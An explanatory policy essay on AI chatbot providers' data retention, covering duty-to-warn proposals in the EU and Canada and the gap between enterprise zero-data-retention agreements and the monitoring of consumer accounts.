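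The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly when they learn of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is debatable. In Canada, privacy commissioner Philippe Dufresne said in May that the duty to disclose risks was an important question that Parliament might take up, according to paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general has since asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

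A duty to warn could have unwelcome effects on how providers handle stored conversations. A provider liable only for threats it knows about has a reason to read less, while one liable for anything in its log has a reason to report too many people. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by protecting a provider from liability if it follows a published procedure, records its reasons and lets an outside body inspect a sample of its decisions, including decisions not to report.

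### Who can get zero data retention

Large organisations can obtain zero data retention (ZDR), but ordinary users generally can't. Axios notes that OpenAI's ZDR controls don't cover its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use its Mythos-class models. An eligible bank can therefore discuss a takeover with Fable 5 without Anthropic keeping a copy, an option unavailable to an individual subscriber who asks about a cancer diagnosis or a violent partner.

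There are good reasons to treat business and consumer accounts somewhat differently. A bank has a known identity and a team that monitors its staff, while an attacker can open many consumer accounts cheaply. A bank's zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement also protects thousands of clients who never chose to use the model. Van Rootselaar used ordinary ChatGPT accounts. If those accounts had been under ZDR, real-time classifiers could still have flagged her conversations, but reviewers would have had little or no text from which to judge the danger.

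These reasons justify monitoring consumer accounts more closely as a group, but they don't make any particular user suspicious. Suppose 1 in 100,000 consumer sessions is malicious, compared with 1 in 2 million of a bank's sessions. A consumer session would be 20 times more likely to be malicious, but the provider would still be keeping the text of 99,999 harmless consumer sessions for each malicious one.

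Bargaining power also explains part of the difference. Anthropic developed its customer-held storage with more than 100 business customers and consulted every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Its announcement mentions no consumer or privacy groups. A lawyer who works alone has the same duty of confidentiality as one at a large firm, but may find it much harder to qualify for this storage.

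Providers could narrow the gap without giving everyone zero data retention (ZDR). They could let individuals with a professional duty of secrecy apply for it, although proving that duty would require an identity check that would itself reduce their privacy. They could also tell individual users whenever an employee had read their conversations, delaying the notice during an investigation.
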